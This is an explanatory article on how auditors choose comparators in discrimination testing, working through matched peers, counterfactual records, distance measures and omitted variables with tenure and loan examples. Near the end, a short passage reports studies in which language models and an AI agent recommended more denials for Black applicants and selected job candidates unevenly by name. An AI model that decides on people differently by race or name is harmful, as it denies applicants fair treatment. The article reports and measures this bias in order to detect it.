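# Comparator choice in discrimination testing: counterfactual representatives and matched peers

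## The complaint, the comparator and the record of decisions

Discrimination testing gathers evidence on whether a decision-maker, such as an employer, a bank or a university, treated someone worse because of a characteristic like sex or race. An auditor compares the decision one person received with the decision that a similar person from another group received, or would have received, and asks whether group membership explains the difference. Courts, economists and, since the late 2000s, computer scientists have built on this comparison, using methods that differ mainly in who counts as similar.

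In *Mutatis Mutandis*, Álvarez and Ruggieri (2024) use an invented university to show that the choice of comparator alone can decide whether a complainant has a case. The university looks only at publication counts when it grants tenure, a permanent academic post. It refuses Clara, who has published 12 papers, and she complains of sex discrimination. Compared with Mike, she has no case, because he also has 12 papers and the university refused him too. But Clara is a mother. Suppose that motherhood kept her from writing some papers that she would have written as a man. Her closest likeness might then be Vincent, who has 18 papers and recently got tenure, and compared with him she does have a case.

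Álvarez and Ruggieri complain that auditors choose Mike by default, but they do not argue that Vincent is the right choice and Mike the wrong one.

The case for Vincent depends on a gap of six papers, and researchers dispute whether such a gap exists. The example draws on Morgan, Way and colleagues (2021), *The unequal impact of parenthood in academia*, which surveyed 3,064 tenure-track academics in computer science, business and history in the United States and Canada and linked their answers to their publication records. In computer science, mothers published on average 17.6 fewer papers than fathers in the ten years after a child's birth. Since 2000 that gap has shrunk to 5.4, close to the six in the example. In business and history, mothers trailed fathers by only 3.5 and 3.1 papers over the whole early career, so Vincent would need a smaller lead if Clara were a historian. Childless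 women in computer science also published 5.2 fewer papers than childless men, so an auditor must decide whether to add back the effect of motherhood alone or the whole difference between the sexes. All of these figures are group averages and don't measure how many papers Clara herself lost.

More recent work gives reason to doubt that there is a stable figure to add back. Ruberto, Alesci and colleagues (2026), in *Parenthood and care in academia*, pooled earlier studies and found no average difference distinguishable from zero between mothers and fathers, or between parents and non-parents. Results varied so widely across the studies that the pooled average means little. In their own survey, parenthood had no robust link with publications per year once they controlled for other factors, and the result did not differ between women and men. But one of those factors was the division of childcare,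 which is the most likely way motherhood would reduce output, so the null result cannot rule out a loss caused by childcare. Hong, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Parenthood Penalties in Academia*, found in a survey of 5,670 American and Canadian academics that childcare responsibilities explain part of the gender gap in achievement. Some adjustment for Clara therefore looks defensible, but its size is uncertain. Proposing Mike as the comparator in effect sets the adjustment at zero, and anyone who proposes Vincent has to defend a particular number.

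### The terms of a complaint

Clara is the *complainant*, the person whose claim of discrimination the auditor is testing. Mike and Vincent are candidates for the *comparator*, the person or record whose outcome the auditor compares with hers. Unlike the complainant, the comparator need not be a real person.

Sex is the *protected attribute* here, a characteristic on which the law forbids discrimination. Which attributes are protected depends on the setting. According to *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues, 2023), EU directives cover race or ethnic origin, sex, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation in employment, but only race or ethnic origin and sex for goods and services. Income is on neither list, so these directives do not forbid a bank from turning down applicants because they are poor.

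The auditor looks for comparators in the *decision dataset*, a table of applicants' recorded attributes and the decisions they received. Each row contains an applicant's ordinary attributes (usually written *x*), protected attribute (*a*) and decision (*y*). Clara's row reads 12 papers, female, refused. Mike's reads 12 papers, male, refused, and Vincent's reads 18 papers, male, granted. The table doesn't record why Clara has 12 papers and not 18. Anyone who wants to adjust her count needs knowledge from outside the table, such as the research on parenthood that Álvarez and Ruggieri use.

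Complainants seldom have this table. They know their own record and result, and the decision-maker holds the rest. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) describes a rejected job applicant who sues over an automated screening system and needs enough access to see whether it treated similar applicants differently. The employer may answer that it has since replaced that version of the system, or that an outside vendor controls it. Weerts and colleagues describe the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax administration wrongly accused parents of fraud over a decade. Parents who asked for their files received page after page of blacked-out text.

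A comparison drawn from such a table can supply *prima facie evidence*, which is enough to make the decision-maker answer the claim but not to settle it. The Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2004/113/EC* (2004), which covers sex discrimination in goods and services, requires the respondent to prove that there was no discrimination once complainants establish facts from which a court may presume it. EU employment law shifts the burden in the same way. Vincent's tenure would therefore not win Clara her case, but the university would have to explain its decision. It might reply that counting papers is a fair way to choose professors. Álvarez and Ruggieri stress that every quantitative test of discrimination can supply only prima facie evidence.

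### Direct and indirect discrimination, persons and groups

Direct discrimination occurs when a decision-maker treats someone less favourably, because of a protected attribute, than it treats, has treated or would treat another person in a comparable situation. A landlord who turns away a tenant because of the tenant's race discriminates directly.

Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts one group at a particular disadvantage and the decision-maker cannot justify the rule as an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. A police force that rejects every applicant under 1.70 metres excludes far more women than men, although it applies the same height limit to both.

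Clara alleges indirect discrimination. Her university follows a *blind rule*, a decision rule that does not take the protected attribute as an input. Žliobaitė (2015), in *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning*, explains why such a rule can still discriminate. She describes a "twin test" for direct discrimination: twins who share every characteristic except gender should receive the same prediction. A blind rule passes automatically because it does not use gender. Redlining, in which banks refused loans to residents of selected neighbourhoods, passed the equivalent test for race, since neighbours of different races got the same answer. But the excluded neighbourhoods were disproportionately non-white, so the harm fell mostly on non-white applicants.

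Most of the measures in Žliobaitė's survey test for indirect discrimination by comparing groups, and such comparisons are still standard in hiring audits. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) applies the US employment regulator's test, which looks for gaps between groups' selection rates that are both large enough to matter in practice and unlikely to be due to chance. Of 34 management positions, nine had such a gap to the disadvantage of Black applicants. This result is about positions and does not identify any applicant who would have advanced if they had been white.

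Testing one person's claim means asking whether that person would have been treated differently if, for example, their sex had been different. The answer can differ from what the group rates suggest. A bank that approves half of its female applicants and half of its male ones may still have refused a particular woman whom it would have approved as a man, if it also approved another woman whom it would have refused as a man. Conversely, a bank with a wide gap in approval rates may have refused a particular woman only because she was so deep in debt that no bank would have lent to her, whatever her sex.

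In practice, a claim can still draw on both kinds of evidence. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) points out that the victim of indirect discrimination must show that a seemingly neutral rule disproportionately affects a protected group. Statistics can help, though EU courts do not require them. Comparing more than one pair also helps to rule out chance. In *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, Alvarez and Ruggieri (2025) liken the problem to checking whether a coin is fair, which takes more than one toss. The difference between Clara's and Vincent's outcomes may be a fluke, but it is part of a pattern if the university granted tenure to most men with about 18 papers and refused most women with about 12. Auditors therefore usually search the dataset for several near neighbours and compare rates of refusal among them.

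### Two choices inside every comparator

An auditor choosing a comparator makes two decisions, which are often conflated. The first is whether to use a real person from the dataset or a constructed record. The second is how to treat the other attributes when the protected one changes. In a *held-fixed comparison*, known in the literature as *ceteris paribus* ("all else being equal"), only the protected attribute differs. In an *adjusted comparison*, known as *mutatis mutandis* (roughly "with the necessary changes made"), the attributes that the protected attribute affects also change.

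Álvarez and Ruggieri define both comparisons through a distance between records. In the held-fixed version, a comparator with attributes *x′* must belong to the other group and satisfy

d(x, x′) ≤ ε,

where *d* measures how far apart two records are and ε is a small tolerance. The distance ignores the protected attribute, so Mike lies at distance zero from Clara and Vincent at distance six. The adjusted version replaces *d* with a distance *d̃* that takes the protected attribute into account:

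d̃((x, a), (x′, a′)) ≤ ε.

If Clara has six fewer papers because she is a woman, then a woman with 12 papers and a man with 18 are at distance zero, and Mike is now six papers away. The two definitions pick out the same comparators when the protected attribute does not influence the rest of the record. Both allow the comparator to be real or fictitious, which gives four combinations.

| | Other attributes held fixed | Other attributes adjusted |
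|---|---|---|
| **Real person** | Mike: 12 papers, refused | Vincent: 18 papers, granted tenure |
| **Constructed record** | A copy of Clara's file with only the sex changed: 12 papers, so refused | Clara's counterfactual record: 18 papers if the adjustment is six, so granted tenure |

Mike is a *matched peer*, a real person in the decision dataset with a similar record and a different protected attribute. The record in the opposite corner is a *counterfactual representative*, a constructed record of what the complainant would have looked like with a different protected attribute. An auditor who moves from one to the other changes both whether the comparator is real and whether its record is adjusted, so if the verdict changes too, the move alone cannot show which change was responsible. In the table, Clara's claim fails with both comparators in the left-hand column, and both in the right-hand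 column support it, so the verdict depends only on the adjustment. Whether the comparator exists makes no difference here because Mike and Vincent fit their cells exactly, which real people in a dataset rarely do.

A real comparator comes with a real decision, but the dataset may contain nobody suitable. An auditor can always construct a record instead, but must then work out what the decision on it would have been. That is easy when the decision-maker is a formula the auditor can run again, and much harder when it is a committee of professors. In hiring, researchers have got round this difficulty by sending employers pairs of invented CVs that are identical except for the name and recording which ones get a callback.

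Holding the other attributes fixed requires only a measure of similarity, but adjusting them requires a theory of how sex affected the record. An auditor can write this theory as a structural causal model, a set of equations for how each attribute depends on its causes, though the theory may be wrong. Comparing Clara with Mike is open to a different objection, because he may have written his 12 papers under easier conditions than she had.

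### A bank loan as a running example

Academic careers are awkward to put into equations, and a loan is simpler. The following case is invented. A bank approves an application if

salary + 5 × account balance > 225,000.

A woman with a salary of 80,000 and a balance of 24,000 applies. Her score is 80,000 + 120,000 = 200,000. The bank refuses her, and she complains of sex discrimination. The rule is blind, since it uses only salary and balance.

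The formula comes from a simulation by Alvarez and Ruggieri, who generated 5,000 applicants in a world where being a woman lowers both salary and balance. Approved women made up 13.5% of all applicants and approved men 40%. Since about 34% of the applicants were women, the bank approved roughly 39% of the women and 61% of the men. A gap of that size would be a natural starting point for an indirect discrimination claim under the EU directive on goods and services. The American counterpart of indirect discrimination is disparate impact. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator of consumer lending, has stopped using it under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, as Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026) reported. The change took effect on 21 July 2026. It is unclear whether courts will accept the agency's reading of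 the statute, according to a law firm's briefing, Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026).

The approval rates do not show whether the bank would have lent to this applicant had she been a man. The bank also refuses a man with her exact salary and balance, who scores the same 200,000, whether he is a real customer or a copy of her file with the sex changed. Her claim can succeed only if the comparison is adjusted by a large enough amount. She is 25,000 points short, and the rule counts each unit of balance five times, so an extra 5,000 in the account would bring her exactly to the threshold. She would then need one more unit of salary to be approved.

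## Matched peers: finding real people with a similar record

Situation testing began as an experiment with human testers. After a complaint about an employer, for example, investigators send pairs of people to apply for the same job. The members of each pair have equivalent education, experience and skills but differ in sex or race, so a consistent difference in how the employer treats them is evidence of discrimination. In 2011 Thanh, Ruggieri and Turini replaced the testers with a search through past decisions. The auditor looks in the decision dataset for applicants from both groups whose records resemble the complainant's and compares the decisions they received.

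Old records show how an employer behaved at the time, while testers sent out after a complaint show how it behaves now. But an auditor working from records is limited to the people who applied, and can't write matching CVs as investigators do for testers. If a bank's files contain no man with the complainant's exact salary and balance, the auditor must decide how similar a man has to be to serve as a comparator. Much of the later work on situation testing deals with that problem.

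### From a complaint to a difference in refusal rates

The auditor first chooses the attributes on which applicants should be alike, excluding the protected attribute and anything else the decision-maker has no lawful reason to use. Leaving out relevant attributes can make discrimination appear where there was none. *Causal Inference for Social Discrimination Reasoning* (Qureshi, Kamiran and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the University of California, Berkeley, where men were more likely than women to be admitted in 1973. Within departments, there was a small bias in favour of women, but women had applied more often to the competitive ones. An auditor who ignored departments would have matched many of these women with men who had applied to less competitive departments.

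Matching people on too many characteristics can hide real discrimination. Lenders (2024), in *Targeted Approaches Against Discrimination*, gives the example of postcodes. A postcode may indicate an applicant's wealth, which a lender may fairly consider, but it may also stand in for race. If the auditor matches on postcode, the peers of a Black applicant from a redlined district will mostly be white people from the same district, whom the bank also refused. Without that restriction, her peers can come from anywhere in the city, and the bank may find her refusal much harder to explain.

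With the attributes settled, the auditor defines a distance between records and finds the *k* nearest applicants in the complainant's own group and the *k* nearest in the other group. The complainant herself doesn't count. In the notation of Alvarez and Ruggieri, the result is

Δp = p_c − p_t,

where, in a woman's complaint, *p_c* is the share of refusals among the *k* women and *p_t* the share among the *k* men. The auditor reports potential discrimination if Δp is greater than τ, the tolerated difference. The usual choice for τ is zero, on the view that women and men with similar records should face refusal equally often, but a court could set another figure. Suppose the bank refused eight of the ten women closest to the complainant and five of the ten closest men. The difference is 0.3, which is enough if τ is zero and not enough if τ is 0.35. Whether a gap of three people in ten could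 be due to chance is a separate question, for which auditors use confidence intervals.

A small *k* keeps the matches close to the complainant, but a single odd decision can then change the rate substantially. Increasing *k* makes the rate more stable but adds people who resemble the complainant less. The nearest-neighbour benchmark in *Discrimination in machine learning algorithms* (2022) uses a *k* of 32.

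Lenders and Calders (2021), in *Learning a Fair Distance Function for Situation Testing*, score a refused woman by the share of approvals among the men most like her, without checking similar women. Iritie and Lenders (2024), in *From Laws to Algorithms*, object that this can make equal treatment of the two groups look like discrimination. If the bank approved nine of the ten most similar men and also nine of the ten most similar women, the refused woman's outcome is unusual, but her sex does not explain it.

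### Gower's distance and two men at the bank

Salaries and balances run on different scales, and many records also contain categories, such as type of job. Thanh, Ruggieri and Turini dealt with this by using what amounts to Gower's distance, which puts the difference on each attribute on a scale from 0 to 1 and takes the average:

d(x, x′) = (1/p) Σᵢ dᵢ(xᵢ, x′ᵢ),

where *p* is the number of attributes. For a numerical attribute,

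dᵢ(xᵢ, x′ᵢ) = |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| / (maxᵢ − minᵢ),

which is the gap between the two applicants divided by the gap between the highest and lowest values in the dataset. For a category, *dᵢ* is 0 if the two applicants match and 1 if they don't.

The bank's complainant has a salary of 80,000 and a balance of 24,000. Suppose that salaries in the dataset span 100,000 and balances span 40,000. One male applicant earns 84,000 and has 25,200 in his account. His distance from her is

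½ × (4,000/100,000 + 1,200/40,000) = ½ × (0.04 + 0.03) = 0.035.

Another earns 88,000 and has 27,800, which gives

½ × (8,000/100,000 + 3,800/40,000) = ½ × (0.08 + 0.095) = 0.0875.

| Applicant | Salary | Balance | Distance | Bank's score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complainant | 80,000 | 24,000 | 0 | 200,000 | refused |
| Nearer man | 84,000 | 25,200 | 0.035 | 210,000 | refused |
| Farther man | 88,000 | 27,800 | 0.0875 | 227,000 | approved |

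Suppose the bank refused the two nearest women and the nearest man but approved the second-nearest man. The difference in refusal rates then depends on *k*, the number of neighbours taken from each group. With *k* = 1, the difference is 1 − 1 = 0. With *k* = 2, it is 1 − ½ = 0.5, even though the bank applied the same formula to everyone and approved the second man because he had more money.

A plain average of scaled differences gives some attributes more weight than others. In this dataset an extra 1,000 in the account adds 0.0125 to the distance, while an extra 1,000 of salary adds 0.005. Balance therefore counts two and a half times as much as salary, whereas in the bank's formula it counts five times as much. The ratio depends on the two spans, so one very rich customer could change it. If a single applicant's savings stretched the span of balances to 400,000, the farther man's distance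 would fall from 0.0875 to about 0.045, even though neither his record nor the complainant's had changed. If the auditor adds a category such as type of job, a mismatch there contributes as much as the whole gap between the lowest and the highest salary.

### Capping the distance

The *k* nearest people may still have records very different from the complainant's. Iritie and Lenders therefore drop *k* and count everyone within a maximum distance *m*. To set *m*, they measure the distance from each person in the dataset to their nearest neighbour, then take the third quartile of those distances plus one and a half times the interquartile range, a common cut-off for outliers. If nobody from the other group is within *m*, the complainant gets no score and can look for other kinds of evidence. When several applicants have identical records but received different decisions, an auditor looking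 for the *k* nearest has to pick among them arbitrarily. Using a maximum distance avoids this by including them all. Alvarez and Ruggieri mention a compromise that keeps *k* and adds a maximum distance.

At the bank, a cap of 0.05 would admit the nearer man and exclude the farther one. The complainant would reach the threshold with another 5,000 in her account, which adds 0.0625 to Gower's distance. Making up any of the shortfall through salary instead would add more. The bank therefore cannot have approved anyone at that distance or closer, so her claim fails under any cap up to 0.0625, however many neighbours the auditor finds. The formula for *m* reflects only how crowded the dataset is, so an auditor who uses it still has to explain why differences of that size shouldn't matter to a lender.

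### Weighting the attributes

The weight given to each attribute can change which peer is nearest. Lenders gives the example of a bank that refused a Black applicant with a past default. The bank approved one white applicant who asked for a loan in the same size range but had never defaulted, and another who had defaulted but asked for a smaller loan. Leaving race and postcode aside, each differs from the Black applicant on one attribute, so with equal weights they are equally good peers. If past default has more weight than loan size, the white applicant who had defaulted becomes the closer peer, and the bank can no longer cite the default as its reason for the refusal.

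*Situation Testing-Based Discrimination Discovery* (Zhang, Wu and Wu, 2016) takes the weights from a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to their effects. The method counts only attributes with an arrow leading straight to the decision. Suppose a university's records include each applicant's chosen subject, test score, height and weight, and only the subject and score affect admission. Two applicants with the same subject and score are then perfect peers, even if their builds are very different. For each attribute that counts, the auditor replaces the complainant's value with the other person's, works out how much this changes the probability of a favourable decision, and multiplies that change by the ordinary difference in values. If applicants with a B get in as often as those with an A, and those with a C never do, a B is close to an A but far from a C.

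The bank's exact formula shows a weakness in changing one attribute at a time. Raising only the complainant's salary to 88,000 gives 208,000 points, and raising only her balance to 27,800 gives 219,000. Both totals still lead to a refusal. Because neither change alters the decision by itself, the farther man is at distance zero from her even though the bank approved him. Probabilities estimated from real decisions would seldom be this clear-cut, but an auditor should still check the combined effect of the differences.

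Getting the graph is the bigger problem. Lenders notes that experts cannot always supply one, and that a single missing arrow can change the distances considerably. Maasch, Gan and colleagues, in *Local Causal Discovery for Structural Evidence of Direct Discrimination*, add that methods for learning a whole graph from data can give unstable results on finite samples. Zhang and colleagues use the graph to decide which differences between two applicants matter. They leave the complainant's own record as it is, so this is still not an adjusted comparison.

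Lenders and Calders avoid the graph by learning the weights from the decisions themselves. They use a weighted distance,

d_w(x, x′) = √(Σᵢ wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²),

and look for weights that put people with the same decision close together and people with different decisions far apart. They do this within each group *g* and add up the results, so that the weights minimise

Σ_g [S_g(w) − D_g(w)] + λ‖w‖².

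Here *S_g* is the average squared distance between members of the group who received the same decision, and *D_g* is the same average for members who received different decisions. The last term keeps the weights small, and λ controls how strongly.

No pair contains people from both groups, which keeps many proxies for race or sex out of the distance. Suppose a bank refuses Black applicants because of their race, and most of them live in a few postcodes. Postcode will predict refusal across the whole dataset, but not among Black applicants alone or white applicants alone, so its weight is zero. Lenders and Calders found that their distance improved on existing situation testing methods, especially when the data contained irrelevant attributes. Iritie and Lenders later built the same kind of learned weights into an extension of Gower's distance, which handles categories more easily.

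Learned weights reproduce whatever standard the decision-maker applied within each group, even if that standard is itself discriminatory. In the example of the police force with the height limit of 1.70 metres, height separates accepted from rejected applicants among both women and men, so it gets a substantial weight. The peers of a rejected woman of 1.65 metres will tend to be men of about her height, whom the force also rejected, so the auditor finds no difference. A causal graph would lead to the same peers, because height directly affects the decision. In either case, the auditor would miss the indirect discrimination that the height limit causes.

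Lenders also discusses proposals to learn a distance from human judgement, for instance by asking people how similar two applicants are. This adds a view other than the decision-maker's, but it is slow and people may answer inconsistently.

### Reweighting the neighbours

Qureshi and colleagues leave the neighbourhood alone and change how much each person in it counts. Even among near neighbours, women and men may differ in ways that affect the decision. In a dataset of salaries, for example, the women may work fewer hours than the men, and shorter hours may explain some of the lower pay. To correct for this they estimate a propensity score *e(x)*, the probability that a person with record *x* belongs to the protected group. In a sex discrimination case, each man then receives the weight

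w(x) = e(x) / (1 − e(x)),

so a man counts for more if his record is more typical of women.

In the worked example, a refused woman has 15 near neighbours, seven women and eight men. Four of the women and three of the men were refused, so the plain difference in refusal rates is 4/7 − 3/8 = 0.196. If the refused men have a propensity score of 0.5, each gets a weight of 1, and if the five approved men have a score of 0.8, each gets a weight of 4. The men's refusal rate becomes 3/(3 + 20) = 3/23, and the difference rises to 0.441. In this case, the approved men had the records most like the women's, which makes the women's refusals harder to explain. If the scores were swapped, the men's rate would be 12/17 and the difference would fall to about −0.13, which would suggest that the decision-maker favoured women.

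Researchers also use propensity scores for the matching itself, pairing people from the two groups whose scores are close. The score measures only how typical a record is of women, so a man with a high salary and a small balance might have the same score as a woman with a low salary and a large balance. Such pairs may be useful for estimating an average over many people, but a judge hearing an individual complaint would be unlikely to accept that these two are alike.

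### Two ways to read a matched peer

Suppose the search finds a man whose record is almost the same as the complainant's and whose loan the bank approved. On the more modest reading, his case shows how this bank treated someone with that record. The bank lent to him and refused her, which is a fact about its conduct even if the two applicants differ in other ways. To establish it, the auditor needs accurate records and some assurance that the bank had the same policy in force on both occasions. The bank then has to explain the difference, and it may have a good explanation.

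The more ambitious reading takes him as a stand-in for the complainant's unseen outcome, the decision she would have received as a man. Nobody can observe that decision. The twins in Žliobaitė's test, as Shingaki and Kuroki (2024) point out, are a counterfactual situation, which measures based on observed data alone cannot evaluate. The man's outcome can fill the gap only if

P(Y_m = refused | x, woman) = P(Y = refused | x, man),

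where *Y_m* is the decision that an applicant with record *x* would receive if the bank were dealing with a man. An auditor can estimate the right-hand side by counting men in the dataset. The left-hand side has to be inferred, and the inference needs several assumptions.

The women and the men must not differ in any unrecorded way that affects the decision. Suppose the loan officers also knew whether an applicant had a guarantor, men had one more often, and the table omits this. The officers would then approve men more often than women with the same salary and balance, and the auditor would wrongly attribute the effect of guarantors to sex. Qureshi and colleagues call this assumption "strong ignorability" and admit that it is hard to establish. On the modest reading, the auditor doesn't need the assumption, and the bank can bring up guarantors in its defence.

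The dataset must also have overlap, meaning that it contains both women and men with records like the complainant's. This requires the propensity score, *e(x)*, to lie strictly between 0 and 1. Each attribute an auditor adds leaves less room for an unrecorded difference but makes matches harder to find. Qureshi and colleagues advise against including too many attributes, and they remove those that nearly duplicate group membership. If the university recorded maternity leave and the auditor insisted on matching it, Clara would have no male peers.

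Any remaining distance between the two records must be too small to affect the decision. The farther man at the bank fails this test because his extra money got him approved. The decision on one applicant must also not depend on the decision on the other. If the university had only one permanent post to fill, Vincent's success could be the reason for Clara's refusal, and his result would be weak evidence of how she would have fared in his place.

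Even if all of this holds, the neighbours give only a probability, which may not settle what would have happened to a particular woman. If a committee approves half of the men with a certain record, a refused woman with the same record might have been approved or refused as a man. The bank's formula refuses every man who scores 200,000, so it would certainly have refused a man with her salary and balance. But she might have had a different salary and balance as a man. A matched peer can show how she would have been treated as a man only if her sex affected neither, and in Alvarez and Ruggieri's simulated world, being a woman lowers both.

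### What a real person offers

Matched peers keep most of their appeal on the modest reading. The decision about the peer actually happened, which matters most when a committee made it. A simple measure like Gower's distance also needs no model of society, so both sides can agree that the bank approved a certain man even if they disagree completely about why women earn less.

A lay person can also check the comparison. For example, a judge can put two loan files side by side and see where they differ. Lenders notes that auditors find broad patterns of unfairness easier to grasp when they see individual cases of discrimination. Weighting loses some of this advantage, because a refusal rate of 3/23 among eight men is harder to explain than a difference between two salaries. Lenders also stresses that a human auditor must still judge whether the neighbours are similar enough.

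### Who counts as similar

That judgement is partly about values. Wilson and Martinez, in *Improved Heterogeneous Distance Functions*, point out that no distance function can be better than every other across all possible problems, and that a function performs well when it suits the problem. They were writing about prediction, where researchers can test a distance function by checking whether its predictions come true. An auditor has no comparable test, because whether two applicants count as alike depends on what the decision-maker was entitled to consider.

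Alvarez and Ruggieri trace non-discrimination law to Aristotle's maxim of treating similar people similarly, and they refer readers to the legal scholar Peter Westen for the difficulties with similarity. In *The Empty Idea of Equality* (1982), Westen argued that the maxim is circular. It must be about people who are alike in the respects that matter, since no two people are alike in every respect and everyone is alike in some. But deciding which respects matter requires a rule about how people ought to be treated, and anyone who has such a rule can apply it without mentioning equality. If salary and balance are the proper grounds for a loan, a man with a salary of 80,000 and a balance of 24,000 is the complainant's peer, and the bank was right to refuse them both. If a lender ought to allow for the lower pay that women receive, he is not her peer. Measuring the distance between them more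 carefully won't settle which rule is correct.

The maxim that similar people should be treated similarly also permits some unfair systems. In *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, Fleisher (2021) imagines a system that recommends rejecting every applicant to a college. The system satisfies the maxim, but able applicants still have good reason to complain.

Even if the standard has to come from elsewhere, as Westen argues, an auditor can still learn something from a comparison. The law supplies part of the standard, and the decision-maker's own stated criteria can supply more. A bank that claims to look only at salary and balance can hardly object to being compared on them, and the comparison may reveal that it treated women worse than men with the same salary and balance. Using the decision-maker's criteria works less well for a claim of indirect discrimination, where the complainant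 disputes the criteria themselves.

The other reply is that the auditor can state the judgement openly, as a list of attributes, a set of weights and a cap, so that the parties can contest each item. In the bank's case, no choice of weights on Gower's scaled differences could make the farther man the closer peer, because he differs more from the complainant in both salary and balance. The parties would do better to argue about the cap, and about whether a man with 8,000 more in salary and 3,800 more in the bank is still in a comparable situation.

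## When a matched peer gives the wrong answer

An auditor might try to end the argument about similarity by accepting only perfect matches. For the complainant at the bank, that means a man with a salary of exactly 80,000 and a balance of exactly 24,000. It sounds like the fairest comparison available, but against a blind formula it can never help her. The proof takes two lines:

1. A blind, deterministic rule *b* that uses only recorded attributes gives every applicant the decision y = b(x), whatever their sex.
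2. If a man's record x′ is the same as the complainant's record x, then b(x′) = b(x), so he gets the same decision as she does.

The difference in refusal rates between exact matches is therefore always zero. It would be zero even if employers paid every woman half what they paid men, because each woman is compared with a man who has the same salary. Exact matching cannot reveal indirect discrimination by such a rule.

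Two applicants who received different decisions must therefore have different records. Any difference that situation testing finds under a rule of this kind comes from inexact matching. For example, the man with 88,000 and 27,800 was approved only because his better record took him over the threshold of 225,000 points.

The same thing happened on a larger scale when Alvarez and Ruggieri ran situation testing on their simulated applicants, with 15 neighbours from each group. For the women the method flagged, the bank had refused 59% of the neighbouring women and 15% of the neighbouring men. But the neighbouring women had an average salary of 94,372 and balance of 26,093, which gives 224,837 points, just under the threshold. The neighbouring men averaged 96,182 and 26,347, which gives 227,919, just over it. The simulation has almost no exact matches because the men's salaries are all multiples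 of 10,000 and the women's almost never are.

Situation testing flagged these women because they were near the threshold and their male neighbours happened to be slightly richer. They may still have good claims, but the test did not detect the effect of their sex on their salaries and balances. A woman far below the threshold may have lost much more because of her sex, but the test does not flag her, since the bank refused her male neighbours too. More data would not help her, and it would gradually remove the cases the test did flag, because a larger dataset contains closer matches.

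### When an exact match does reveal something

If two applicants with identical records received different decisions, at least one assumption in the proof must be false. The decision-maker may have used sex, relied on something missing from the dataset, changed the rule between the two decisions or decided partly at random. Suppose the bank secretly deducted 10,000 points from every woman's score. A man with 80,000 and 30,000 would score 230,000 and get his loan, while a woman with the same record would score 220,000 and be turned away. This is direct discrimination, and we can detect it by comparing exact matches. For this reason, Žliobaitė argues that a model should not use the protected attribute when making decisions, although she sees no harm in using it during training to correct for indirect discrimination.

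Language models often see an applicant's race, or a name that suggests it. Bowen, Price, Stein and Yang varied the applicant's race and credit score in real loan applications. According to their abstract, reprinted in Public Citizen's *Study finds large language models produce racial disparities in mortgage lending*, the models recommended more denials and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white ones.

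*AgentFairBench* (2026) applies the same idea to AI agents, using matched profiles that differ only in the name. In one of 34 comparisons, Anthropic's Sonnet model selected 50% of job applicants with names typical of white men and 64.6% of those with names typical of Black women. The ratio is 0.774, below the four-fifths (0.8) threshold that US regulators use as a warning sign. The comparison used only 24 invented profiles, so the result warrants further investigation but is not a finding about any employer's system.

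Human decision-makers can treat identical files differently, but a committee might decide even the same file differently a week later, so a single exact match is weak evidence.

### Facts the dataset leaves out

The proof assumes that the dataset contains everything the decision-maker used, which is rarely true. *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of loan officers who consider payment history when the dataset omits it. Suppose a bank refuses everyone who has missed a payment and approves everyone else. Among ten women and ten men with similar salaries and balances, four women and two men have missed a payment. The auditor sees refusal rates of 0.4 for women and 0.2 for men and reports a difference of 0.2, although the bank ignored sex.

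Missing facts can also hide discrimination. Suppose instead that two of the women and four of the men had missed a payment, and that the bank refused those six people for that reason and two more women because of their sex. Both refusal rates would be 0.4, so the auditor would find no discrimination.

The missing facts can explain much of the racial gap in mortgage denials. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, studied nearly nine million American applications from 2018 and 2019. The denial rate was 9 percentage points higher for Black applicants than for white applicants. The gap fell to 4.3 points when the researchers accounted for recommendations from the automated systems that screen applications for government-backed loans. It fell to 2 points when they added credit scores, debts, loan size relative to property value and other details.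 Lenders have had to report several of these details only since 2018, and the older public fields explain little of the gap.

The researchers then used the automated systems to check whether the data were still incomplete. These systems cannot consider race or neighbourhood, so they should treat applicants with identical records identically. Yet Black applicants were 1.5 percentage points less likely to get a favourable recommendation than white applicants who looked the same in the data. The proof implies that their records differed in some way the researchers could not see, such as cash reserves. Part of the gap could also come from inexact matching, because the researchers sorted credit scores and debt ratios into bands. The corresponding gap was close to zero for Hispanic and Asian applicants.

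A comparison between lenders gave similar evidence. The lenders strictest with white applicants also had the largest unexplained gaps for minority applicants, while the most lenient had almost none. Bhutta and colleagues conclude that unrecorded risks explain at least part of the remaining gap. Few auditors could repeat these checks, which need many lenders and a blind algorithm that uses more information than the auditor has.

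The simplest remedy is to ask the decision-maker for the missing facts. That takes time, can expose private information and makes close matches rarer. If the facts are unavailable, Jung and colleagues recommend a sensitivity analysis, which calculates how strong an unrecorded fact's influence would have to be to change the result. In the first payment example, a fact that always led to refusal would have to be twice as common among the women as among the men to explain the whole difference. The parties can then argue about whether that is plausible, but the calculation cannot show whether such a fact exists.

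Another remedy is to look at how the decisions turned out. *Bias at the Borderline* (2026) examines peer review, where the people who accept or reject papers see the full reviews and the authors' replies as well as the scores. If papers from one group are accepted less often at the same score, the reason may be something legitimate in the reviews or replies. But if the decision-makers hold that group to a higher standard, the papers they accept from it should turn out better than accepted papers from other groups.

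This outcome test can also mislead. In an example from Jung and colleagues, white applicants have either a 95% or a 50% chance of repaying a loan, and Black applicants have either a 99% or a 50% chance. A bank that lends to everyone with at least a 90% chance applies one standard to all, yet its Black borrowers repay more often, so the test wrongly suggests that they faced a higher bar. *Bias at the Borderline* therefore infers discrimination only when the acceptance rates and the later outcomes both point to it. Even then, the method relies on the assumption that a higher score indicates a better paper in the same way for both groups. It also needs outcomes that may take years to appear, and it tests the treatment of a group, so it cannot settle one complainant's case.

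### Attributes that earlier discrimination has shaped

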